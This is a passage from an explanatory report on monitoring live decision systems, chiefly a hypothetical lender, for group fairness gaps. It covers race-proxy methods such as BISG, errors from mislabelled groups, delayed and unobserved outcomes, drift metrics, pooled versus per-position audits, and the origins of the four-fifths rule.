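The effect on gaps between groups was harder to predict. In Arkansas, an early check would have found almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 percentage points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimated rates were wrong by over 10 points. The study left out patients who never reported their race, so a real dashboard would have had even more missing data. Filling in missing records with race estimated from names and addresses did not significantly reduce the errors across all the outcomes.

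### Linking to another dataset

Linkage uses answers people have already given to someone else. For example, North Carolina's public voter register contains names and self-reported race, so a researcher could match the lender's applicants to it by name and address. Applicants who are not on the register are a more serious problem than false matches, which may occur when two people have the same name.

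Suppose 100 of group B's 400 applicants moved to the country recently and can't vote. The lender approves 30% of them and 46% of the other 300, which gives the usual 168 approvals. Group B's approval rate in the linked data would be 46%. If group A's rate there is still 50%, the gap would appear to be 4 points instead of 8.

### Inferring a group from name and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that a person belongs to each ethnic group from their surname and where they live. The method was developed in US health research and relies on census tables. Its formula is

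P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

where r is the group, s the surname and g the area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The sum covers every group r′, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the group B applicant who scored 0.64 has a surname whose bearers are 30% group B and 70% group A, and lives in a postcode that is home to 0.04% of everyone in group B and 0.01% of everyone in group A. The calculation gives 0.30 × 0.0004 = 0.00012 for group B and 0.70 × 0.0001 = 0.00007 for group A. The probability of group B is therefore 0.00012 ÷ (0.00012 + 0.00007), or 63%. Group A was more likely based on the surname alone, but adding the postcode makes group B more likely. The lender can give the applicant a hard label, B, or use weights and count the applicant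 as 0.63 of a person in group B and 0.37 of a person in group A.

BISG assumes that within each group, surname and address are unrelated. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give a counterexample: Asian Americans named Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. The census tables also have gaps. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames.

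BISG has been used in important decisions despite these weaknesses. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it to support a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). Meta uses a version with added noise to check who sees its advertisements.

The accuracy of inferred race varies widely between groups. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested a method that infers race partly from first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Of the people the method labelled White, 86% had reported being White. The corresponding figures were 74% for the label Black and 20% for the residual category "Others". The method also labelled 32% of Black voters as White.

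### How wrong labels change the gap

Suppose that 95% of the applicants whom the lender labels A really belong to group A, and 80% of those it labels B really belong to group B. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to the decision, so mislabelled members of a group are approved as often as its other members. The approval rate among those labelled A is then 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 42% = 49.6%, and among those labelled B it is 0.80 × 42% + 0.20 × 50% = 43.6%. The 8-point gap appears as 6 points. In general,

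apparent gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are right + share of B labels that are right − 1)

which here is 0.08 × (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.06. This matters for alerts. With a threshold of 10 points, a true gap of 12 would appear as 9 and nobody would hear about it. If the lender knows how accurate its labels are, perhaps from applicants who reported their group, it can divide by 0.75 to recover the true gap.

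That correction fails when the errors are related to the decision, which is likely if the labels depend on addresses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a town with two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. A lender that knows only where people live labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poorer one as B.

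The table applies this labelling to different approval rates. The top two rows use Chen and colleagues' examples, and the bottom row changes the rates so that group B does better overall. A positive gap means group A does better. The lender knows only each neighbourhood's mix of groups and its total approvals, and the last column gives the range of gaps consistent with that information.

| Approval rates | True gap | Gap with hard labels | Gap with weights | Possible range |
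|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area: everyone; poorer area: nobody | 40 | 100 | 40 | exactly 40 |
| Richer area: A 70%, B 80%; poorer area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| Richer area: A 50%, B 80%; poorer area: A 20%, B 50% | −18 | 18 | 7 | −42 to 78 |

Hard labels exaggerate the gap in the top row because they count the 30 successful applicants from group B as group A, and the 30 unsuccessful applicants from group A as group B. In the bottom row they reverse the gap, so group B appears to be 18 points behind when it is 18 points ahead. A lender that acted on this figure would widen the true gap.

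Chen and colleagues took about 17 million US mortgage applications that included self-reported race, and estimated race again from the applicants' neighbourhoods alone. Hard labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated them. When the researchers raised the minimum probability for assigning a label from 50% to 90%, hard labels overstated the gaps more, and the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%.

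Xin and colleagues separated the two effects of wrong labels. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average car insurance price for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. Black voters' average price was $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when the groups were based on self-reported race. Mixing up the groups alone would have shrunk the difference to $1.71, but the proxy labels gave $3.42 because their errors were related to prices. The same labels slightly understated the differences for Asian and Hispanic voters. Prices in this study varied only by area, age and sex, so they were likely to be strongly linked to an address-based label. The effect may be smaller where prices depend more on the individual.

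Weighting people by their group probabilities avoids forcing those whose group is uncertain into a single one. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) reports that, on a standard census dataset, replacing probabilities with hard labels removed between about a tenth and more than half of the disparity signal, depending on which racial disparity was measured. But the weighted estimate is exact only if people with the same name and address have the same chance of approval whatever their group. If the lender approves group A more often than group B within each neighbourhood, the weighted estimate understates the gap.

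Estimates made with weights can have large errors. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, estimated how much more often Black voters in North Carolina register as Democrats than White voters do. The true difference was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting gave 24.1, and their own method gave 48.5. Their method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. This is plausible for a credit model that does not use names, but not for a recruiter who reads names on application forms.

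Correcting the model with proxy labels has the same weakness. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that when each person is assigned to their most likely group, equal approval rates across the assigned groups do not generally guarantee equal rates across the true groups.

### What the lender can still conclude

Kallus and colleagues proved that proxies generally cannot determine a gap, however many applications the lender has, except under unrealistically strong conditions. They recommend calculating the full range of gaps that fit the data. In the middle row of the table, the lender knows it approved 73 of the 100 applicants in the richer neighbourhood and 27 of the 100 in the poorer one. If as many of these approvals as possible went to group A, that group received 97 and group B 3. If as many as possible went to group B, it received 57 and group A 43. The gap therefore lies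 between −14 and 94 points.

A range this wide doesn't show which group does better, which is useful to know before accusing anyone of discrimination. The range narrows when names and addresses predict either the group or the decision more accurately. In the top row, neighbourhood completely determines the decision, so the gap must be 40 points even though nobody knows who belongs to which group. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes a way to find all the combinations of group and outcome that fit separate datasets, and to produce estimates even when the datasets disagree.

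Extra assumptions also narrow the range, but they can exclude the true gap. Suppose the lender assumes that group B never does better than group A within the same neighbourhood. The lowest possible gap in the middle row then rises from −14 to 18 points. The true gap of 10 points falls outside this range because group B did better within each neighbourhood. The lender should report the range with and without such an assumption.

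### Testing with paired applications

Suppose the lender runs 1,000 applications through the model twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B, keeping everything else the same. The model approves 60 applications only with the group A name and 20 only with the group B name. Changing the name therefore changed 8% of the decisions and gave group A a net advantage of 4 percentage points. The lender should report both figures, since 40 changes in each direction would also affect 8% of decisions but give a net advantage of zero.

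The method suits language models that read CVs or letters, where a name or a school might affect the result. The lender would learn much less from using it on a scoring model that doesn't use names. Every pair would get the same score, but the 8-point gap between real applicants could persist because of differences in income or employment history.

Choosing what to change is also difficult. Changing only the name may signal ethnicity too weakly. If the lender also changes the postcode and employment history, a difference in scores becomes hard to interpret, because those facts may bear on repayment. The test also leaves out loan officers unless the lender sends the paired applications through the whole process. The test's great advantage is that the lender can run it before launch and after every update without knowing its customers' ethnicity.

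### Measuring gaps without exposing individuals

The other methods need some group data. Airbnb and LinkedIn have published designs that go further than the separate stores and weekly totals described earlier.

Airbnb compares how often hosts accept guests of different perceived races. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how an outside partner assigns each guest a perceived race from a photo and first name. Airbnb uses perceived race because discrimination usually depends on how one person sees another. Before analysis, it changes or removes booking records until each one matches those of at least k − 1 other guests, a standard called k-anonymity. Each set of matching records must also contain several perceived races, so recognising a guest's record does not reveal the guest's assigned race.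 Encryption prevents Airbnb from linking the labels back to named users.

Removing unusual records to anonymise data can hide a gap between groups. In Airbnb's illustration with five guests, hosts accepted 14 of 17 requests from guests perceived as Black (82%) and 3 of 6 from guests perceived as White (50%). With k = 2, the software averages the rejections of two similar guests and removes one guest who had 11 acceptances. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 55%. The effect is much smaller in larger datasets. In Airbnb's simulations, anonymisation raised the smallest change that the company could reliably detect by 0 to 20%. Offsetting a 20% increase takes about 44% more data, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision (1.2² = 1.44).

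Airbnb has since added general checks on how well anonymised data preserve the original. In *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse*, Bloomston, Burke and colleagues (2025) calculate the correlation between the original and anonymised versions of each column, without using perceived race. For the same five guests, the correlation is 0.58 for rejections and 1.00 for acceptances. The calculation leaves out removed guests, so the score of 1.00 does not reflect the deletion that eliminated the gap. Airbnb supplements the column scores with a measure for the whole dataset.

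LinkedIn involves no outside partner. Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe a system in which a testing team holds estimates of members' race, from BISG and the self-report survey, and a product team holds the model's results. The measurement proceeds as follows:

1. Each team encrypts its member IDs with its own key, and then encrypts the other team's IDs as well. The order of encryption makes no difference, so the teams can match members without seeing each other's IDs.
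2. The product team also encrypts the model's results, using a method that allows addition without decryption.
3. The testing team weights the encrypted results by each member's race probabilities and adds them up for six groups.
4. The product team decrypts only the six totals.

This is called secure two-party computation. LinkedIn also randomly changes some self-reported labels at the start, so nobody can be sure that a given label is true. This is a form of differential privacy, in which a smaller value of a setting called ε means more noise. With k groups, a label stays the same with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1). With six groups and LinkedIn's ε of 4.5, the probability is 94.74%, so 5.26% of labels change.

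Even such a low rate can make most of a small group's labels wrong. Suppose 10,000 people report their group and 100 of them belong to the smallest. About 95 keep that label, but about 104 people from other groups receive it by chance, so fewer than half of those with the label belong to the group. If the group's true approval rate is 30% and everyone else's is 50%, the 20-point gap appears as about 9.5 points. A group of 6,000 would hardly be affected, since about 99% of its labels would be right. More data does not solve the problem, because the proportions stay the same. An analyst who knows how often labels are changed can correct for it, but the estimate becomes less precise. At LinkedIn the noise affects only the self-reported labels, which are a small part of the data.

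Adding noise to totals also distorts results for small groups most. If noise changes the count of approvals by 5, the approval rate changes by 1.25 percentage points for a group of 400 applicants and by 25 points for a group of 20.

### What the law allows

EU data-protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health unless an exception applies. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so monitoring gaps between men and women is legally easier than monitoring gaps between ethnic groups. Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since July 2026, widens the exception for finding and correcting bias. The earlier rule covered only providers of high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The exception now also covers deployers, and providers of other AI systems, where the bias could harm health, safety or fundamental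 rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The processing must be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed "necessary", and the Council and the Parliament raised the standard, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU's data-protection authorities had also asked for strict necessity, the National Law Review reports. The lender could reasonably argue that synthetic data would not be enough, because it doesn't record how real applicants fared. The lender would have more trouble justifying the processing of every applicant's ethnicity data if a yearly sample would reveal the same bias.

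The safeguards described earlier, including pseudonyms, restricted access and deletion, apply to everyone who uses the exception. The digital-rights group EDRi still argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the new law weakens or complicates the protection of sensitive data. Article 4a does not require anyone to test for bias, and it does not require applicants to say which group they belong to, so a lender may be allowed to measure a gap between groups but lack the data to do it.

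In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* guidance lists exceptions, including self-tests that lenders run to check their own compliance and data that other rules require. A separate law requires mortgage lenders to collect data on race and ethnicity, so researchers often study mortgages, while lenders and regulators rely on proxies for credit cards and car loans.

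Lenders' legal incentive to look for gaps has also weakened. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed from Regulation B the principle of "disparate impact", under which a neutral policy can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than another. It is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The Bureau also narrowed its rule on collecting data about small-business loans, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Some state insurance regulators have moved in the other direction. Xin and colleagues cite a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular letter in New York that explicitly raise the possibility of inferring race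 where insurers have not collected it.

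## Calculating fairness figures from live decisions

Once the lender knows or has estimated each applicant's group, it has to choose which decisions to count. It can calculate a gap of 8 points or 12 from the same log, depending on how many weeks it includes, or no gap at all if it combines products that it should have examined separately.

### Choosing the monitoring window

A fixed window covers a set period, such as Monday to Friday, then starts again from zero. A sliding window covers the most recent decisions, dropping the oldest as each new one arrives. A whole-history window keeps every decision since launch. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes whole-history monitors that update their estimate after every observation.

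Short windows are noisy because chance affects who applies on a given day. Long windows are steadier but slow to show a change. In the table, the lender's assumed true gap is 8 points for 50 weeks and then jumps to 12. The measured gap should fall within the margin of error of the true gap about 95% of the time.

| Window | Group B applicants | Margin of error (points) | Expected gap one week after the jump | Expected gap four weeks after |
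|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | 80 | ±12 | 12 | 12 |
| One week | 400 | ±5.4 | 12 | 12 |
| Four weeks, sliding | 1,600 | ±2.7 | 9 | 12 |
| Whole history | 20,000 at the time of the jump | ±0.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

Four times as much data only halves the margin of error. The daily figure is almost useless for this lender, since a true gap of 8 points could easily appear as zero or 16. The whole-history figure is very precise but would take another 50 weeks to reach 10 points. It suits an annual report on how the lender has treated people since launch, but it is a poor way to notice that something broke last month.

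Fixed windows can also split a problem across two periods. If a faulty data feed raises the gap to 12 points from Thursday to the following Wednesday, the two weekly figures will be about 9.6 and 10.4. A five-day sliding window would show the full 12-point gap on Wednesday evening. However, neighbouring sliding windows share most of their decisions. One unusual day stays in the figure for a week, so five high readings in a row are much weaker evidence than they look.

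A window can cover a fixed number of decisions instead of a period, which keeps the margin of error steady when applications fall over Christmas. But both groups' decisions should come from the same dates. Suppose the lender raises its cut-off on Thursday morning and on Friday evening compares the last 400 applicants from each group. If all of group A's 400 applied after the change but only about 160 of group B's did, the comparison would mix the effect of the new cut-off with the difference between the groups.

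Software can also choose the length of the window. In a study of surgical patients, Davis and colleagues used an algorithm called adaptive windowing, which tracked errors in the model's calibration. When the errors grew, it raised an alert and returned a window of recent cases that reflected current performance. They ran it on all patients together, so a deterioration that affected only women, about 9% of cases, might not have triggered an alert.

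Cano and colleagues conclude that no single monitoring strategy suits every system, because the best choice depends on how the surrounding conditions change. This lender could sensibly use a weekly window to catch sudden faults and a quarterly one to catch slow drift.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The lender can calculate approval rates the same evening, but it can't calculate error rates until borrowers repay or default. Suppose it counts a loan as a default if the borrower misses three payments within 12 months. In December 2026, the newest loans with complete outcomes date from December 2025, so the error rates describe last year's applicants, cut-off and model. If the lender introduced a new model in June 2026, it will have no complete error rates for that model until June 2027.

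Including newer loans can make two groups' default rates look different when they are the same. Suppose 10% of borrowers in both groups default within a year, and half of those defaults happen in the first six months. If all of group A's loans are a year old but half of group B's are only six months old, the measured default rates will be 10% for group A and 7.5% for group B. Group B's borrowers look safer only because some of them have had less time to default. Comparing loans of the same age avoids this error.

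Even a short wait for outcomes reduces the usable data. Davis and colleagues left out operations from the last quarter of 2023 so that every remaining patient had a full 30-day follow-up. For slower outcomes the wait can be long. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a test on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The monitor reached no verdict on fairness for the first two years. The paper defends this delay on the grounds that such tools stay in use for much longer, but any unfairness to people assessed in those two years would have gone unflagged at the time.

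A lender can use early signs, such as a missed first payment, to shorten the wait. It then has to use older loans to check that the early sign predicts default equally well in both groups. If group B's borrowers more often miss a first payment because of a delayed bank transfer and then repay in full, a figure based on missed first payments will make them look riskier than they are.

Error rates are also calculated from fewer people than the size of a group suggests. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the true positive rate uses only people who had the outcome, so the number of such people in the smaller group limits its precision. In Davis and colleagues' initial test data, for example, probably fewer than 30 of the roughly 2,600 operations on women ended in death within 30 days. The model that predicted death was clearly more accurate for women than for men, with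 a 95% interval for the gap from 11.2 to 13.7 points. The gap in its true positive rate was 8.6 points, but the interval ran from −22.5 to 21.5, too wide to show which sex had the higher rate.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

The lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, however long it waits. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves, for each of three fairness measures that depend on outcomes, that a gap of zero among approved applicants does not guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants.

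The true positive rate shows the problem most clearly. Everyone who repaid a loan had been approved for it, so the rate calculated from approved loans is always 100%. A dashboard that used only those loans would show equal true positive rates for all groups, whatever the lender did.

In the earlier example, the lender approves 60% of repayers in both groups, so the gap in true positive rates is zero. But the lender sees only that about 768 of group A's 800 borrowers and 154 of group B's 168 repay. If none of group A's refused applicants would have repaid and all of group B's would, the rates would be 100% and 40%, a gap of 60 percentage points. In the opposite case, the rates would be 49% and 100%, a gap of −51 points. The repayment records are consistent with any gap between these extremes.

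Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with a second model that predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how this model's mistakes affect the measured gap. For the difference between groups in the share of applicants who would repay,

estimated gap = true gap + (r_A × e_A − r_B × e_B)

where r is a group's refusal rate and e is the second model's average error on that group's refused applicants, positive if it overestimates repayment. The lender refuses 50% of group A and 58% of group B, and the true gap is 80% − 64% = 16 points. If the second model overestimates repayment by 5 points among group A's refused applicants and underestimates it by 10 among group B's, the estimated gap is 16 + (0.50 × 5 + 0.58 × 10) = 24.3 points.

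The same mistakes would distort the true positive rates in the other direction, making them appear to be 58% for group A and 66% for group B when both are 60%. The second model underestimates how many of group B's refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender appears to have turned away fewer good customers from that group than it did. An analyst could conclude that the lender favours group B.

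The lender cannot directly measure the second model's error on people it refused. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from applicants the lender approved in the past, giving more weight to those who most resemble the refused applicants. This requires some approved applicants who resemble them, perhaps from a time when the cut-off was lower. The method also encourages the lender to approve a wider range of people to learn from the results. In tests, the method came close to the fairness of a system given every true outcome, but the data were partly simulated.

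Researchers rely on simulation because real lending data don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lending simulation in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) gives every applicant a default probability that is hidden from the simulated lender, and produces a repayment outcome only for approved applicants.

A real lender could approve a random 5% of the people it would otherwise refuse. That would add about 12 borrowers a week from group B, or 600 a year, and would eventually let the lender estimate, to within about 4 percentage points, the share of refused group B applicants who would repay. In this example more than half of the 600 would default, which would lose the lender money and damage those borrowers' credit records. The case for random approvals is therefore strongest just below the cut-off, where defaults are less common.

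### Figures that need no outcomes

The table shows what the lender can calculate at each stage.

| Figure | Earliest date | Applicants it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap and impact ratio | Same day | Everyone |
| Differences in scores | Same day | Everyone the model scored |
| Calibration by group | A year later | Approved applicants, so only scores of 0.60 or more |
| Error-rate gaps | A year later | Everyone, but only with estimated outcomes for refused applicants |

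Approval rates are therefore the natural basis for a fast alert, but they depend on the cut-off. Two groups can have equal approval rates at a cut-off of 0.60 and very different ones at 0.65. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) proposed Quantile Demographic Drift (QDD), which compares the groups' whole range of scores and can be calculated without a cut-off or outcomes.

To calculate it, the lender ranks each group's scores separately and divides each ranking into the same number of equal bins. It then compares matching bins, such as the top tenth of group A with the top tenth of group B:

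QDD for bin b = average score of group A in bin b − average score of group B in bin b

Suppose the lender uses two bins. The lower-scoring halves of the two groups average 0.45 and 0.42, and the upper halves average 0.75 and 0.70. QDD is 0.03 for the lower half and 0.05 for the upper half, so the groups differ more among higher-scoring applicants. QDD is in the same units as the score, which makes its size easy to judge.

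Ghosh and colleagues tested QDD on a made-up model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 synthetic job seekers a day. On the second day, they introduced a bug that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. QDD went from an average of $156 to −$8,677. Their software divides QDD among the model's inputs. It attributed most of the change to education, which would lead an engineer to the bug.

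They then checked whether the selection-rate gap or the impact ratio would have caught the bug, using salary cut-offs of $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. Only one of the six results, the impact ratio at $200,000, crossed the 20% alert limit. But the selection-rate gap at $100,000 had grown from about 1 percentage point to about 8, far more than chance would produce with so many people, so a tighter limit would have caught the bug. The test also used a single bin, which reduces QDD to the difference between two average salaries, so it offers little evidence about the value of comparing bins.

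Because QDD does not depend on the cut-off, it also misses changes in policy. When the lender raised its cut-off from 0.60 to 0.65, the selection-rate gap grew from 8 to 10 points, but QDD would not have changed because the scores stayed the same. It would also not detect loan officers overruling the model more often for one group. A difference in scores may reflect a real difference in repayment, which cannot be checked without outcomes. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using QDD alongside conventional figures and acknowledge that someone still has to choose the number of bins and the alert limit. With ten bins, each would contain only 40 of group B's weekly applicants.

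### How totals can hide a gap

A company that sells one kind of model to many customers can calculate a single selection rate for each group across all of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such pooled rates can mislead. It examines pymetrics, a company whose models score job applicants on how they play online games and recommend some of them to the employer. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

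Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of these rates, called the impact ratio, is 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb. The ratios for Asian applicants (53.3% recommended) and Hispanic applicants (56.8%) were also above 0.8.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the difference had to be statistically significant, with z at or above 1.96 in the formula

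z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group under study, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. In the lender's ordinary week, z is 2.9, so the gap between the two selection rates is statistically significant, but their ratio of 0.84 would not count as adverse impact.

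The analysis included only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, which left 772 positions for Black applicants. Of these, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some positive results by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged positions to 5%. After the correction, 82 positions (10.6%) still showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The figure was 5.3% for Asian applicants and below 1% for Hispanic and White applicants.

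These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* illustrates the contrast with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each type of job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 White applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for finance jobs. Both groups have an overall recommendation rate of 50%, but the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.6.

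Overall approval rates can also differ between groups when the rates for each product do not. Suppose the lender approves 52% of applications for small loans and 32% of applications for large ones, from either group. If 90% of group A's applications and half of group B's are for small loans, the overall approval rates are 50% and 42%. The 8-point gap then comes entirely from what people applied for. It may still be unfair, for example if staff steered group B's applicants towards larger loans. The lender should calculate the gap both overall and for each product, and investigate when the two differ.

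Only 40.2% of applicants in the pymetrics study stated their race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so some of the data may be missing because employers refused, not because applicants were reluctant to answer. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact because they could not test positions with too few answers. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the 10.6% figure could be too high or too low if the positions they could test differ from the rest.

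The study also covers one company with an unusual assessment method, and it has no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were. The researchers did not see whom employers finally hired. Adverse impact alone does not prove that an employer broke the law. The analysis pools up to four years of applications to a position, so it does not show when a gap appeared or whether it later closed.

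Even so, the study is strong evidence for monitoring each position after launch. It found gaps even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before use and its researchers had earlier found no worrying differences in the combined data. Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City's official example of a bias audit appears to merge data from several employers, which could hide such gaps.

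### Combinations of groups

Combining different groups of people causes the same problem as combining different jobs. Suppose the lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women in ethnic group A, and 40% of men and 60% of women in ethnic group B, with equal numbers of applicants in all four subgroups. The overall approval rate is then 50% for men, for women and for each ethnic group. The gaps appear only when the rates are broken down by sex and ethnicity together.

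Combined groups become very small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 5,000 patients with diabetes that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, nearly half have fewer than 25 people. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which hides any harm to them.

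Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect unfair treatment, however badly the lender treats them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be. If a model refuses half of all applicants, as the lender's roughly does, a group of 10 needs at least 9 refusals before the difference is statistically significant. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. If the dashboard shows no significant gap for a smaller group, that is not evidence that the lender treats the group fairly or unfairly.

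Ferrara and colleagues recommend a standard significance test when there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group. For smaller groups, they use a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a weak starting assumption and gives a range of plausible gaps. On standard datasets about criminal risk and income, a fixed limit of 10 points flagged small groups whose gaps could have been due to chance and missed a large group whose gap was below the limit but statistically significant.

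Another approach is shrinkage, which moves a small group's figure towards a more reliable one. *MESD* (2026), a paper on whether models' explanations are equally stable across groups, uses a simple version of it. Applied to approval rates, the formula is

adjusted rate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the overall rate, where w = n ÷ (n + λ)

Here n is the size of the group and λ controls the amount of shrinkage. Suppose that in one week the lender approves 5 of 20 older women from group B (25%) and 48.4% of all applicants. With λ = 20, w is 0.5 and the women's adjusted rate is 36.7%. For group B as a whole, with 400 applicants, w is 0.95 and the rate changes only from 42% to 42.3%.

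More advanced methods choose a better target than the overall rate. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) estimates separate effects for each characteristic and each combination, and weights each effect according to the data. Its estimate for older women in group B would therefore draw on results for women, older people and group B. In the paper's tests, the method improved accuracy most for small groups. It can also use summary figures from other organisations that bought the same model. In a test that treated 50 US states and territories as separate customers, this typically halved the error. Herlihy and colleagues' method works similarly and can use other information, such as a patient's medical history.

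Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it also makes groups look more alike. If the lender's true approval rate for older women in group B is 25%, the adjusted figure of 36.7% understates their disadvantage by half. Khodak and colleagues warn that this can make conclusions about fairness too optimistic, and advise also checking confidence intervals. The risk is greatest when a disadvantage affects only a particular combination of characteristics. In the example with approval rates of 60% and 40%, the overall rate for each sex and each ethnicity is 50%, so with little data the method would pull all four combinations towards 50%.

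A longer window avoids this problem because it adds real decisions. If 20 older women from group B apply each week, the lender has 1,040 decisions after a year, enough to measure their approval rate to within about 3 percentage points. The lender could compare groups A and B every week, combinations of sex and ethnicity every quarter, and the smallest combinations once a year. If a group has only six applicants in a year, the lender would learn more from reading their applications than from calculating an approval rate.

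## Where thresholds come from and what they mean

Even if the lender measures the gap accurately, it still has to decide how large a gap should prompt action. In the ordinary week, a gap of 8 percentage points raises no alert because the lender set its threshold at 10, and nothing in the data makes 10 a better choice than 7 or 12. Many thresholds in use today come from an American hiring rule that officials wrote to help them decide which employers to examine more closely.

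### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that employment practices that disproportionately exclude minority candidates can be illegal whatever the employer intended. Congress later wrote this principle, disparate impact, into Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. Officials and employers still had to decide how large a difference in hiring should concern them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, gave a joint answer with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*.

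Under the four-fifths rule in these Guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the rate for white applicants gives impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the rate for American Indian applicants is evidence of adverse impact under the rule.

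The agencies called the 0.8 threshold a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", that would keep their attention on serious discrepancies. A ratio below 0.8 supports an initial inference of adverse impact. The employer can then defend its procedure by showing that it is valid, for example that test scores predict job performance. Other evidence may still prove discrimination even if the ratio is above 0.8.

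Under the official text (EEOC, 2024), a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if it depends on a few people. In one of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%). The ratio is 0.75, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher (20% against 18.75%). The agencies would not assume adverse impact from these figures alone, though they would if the shortfall continued long enough to form a pattern.

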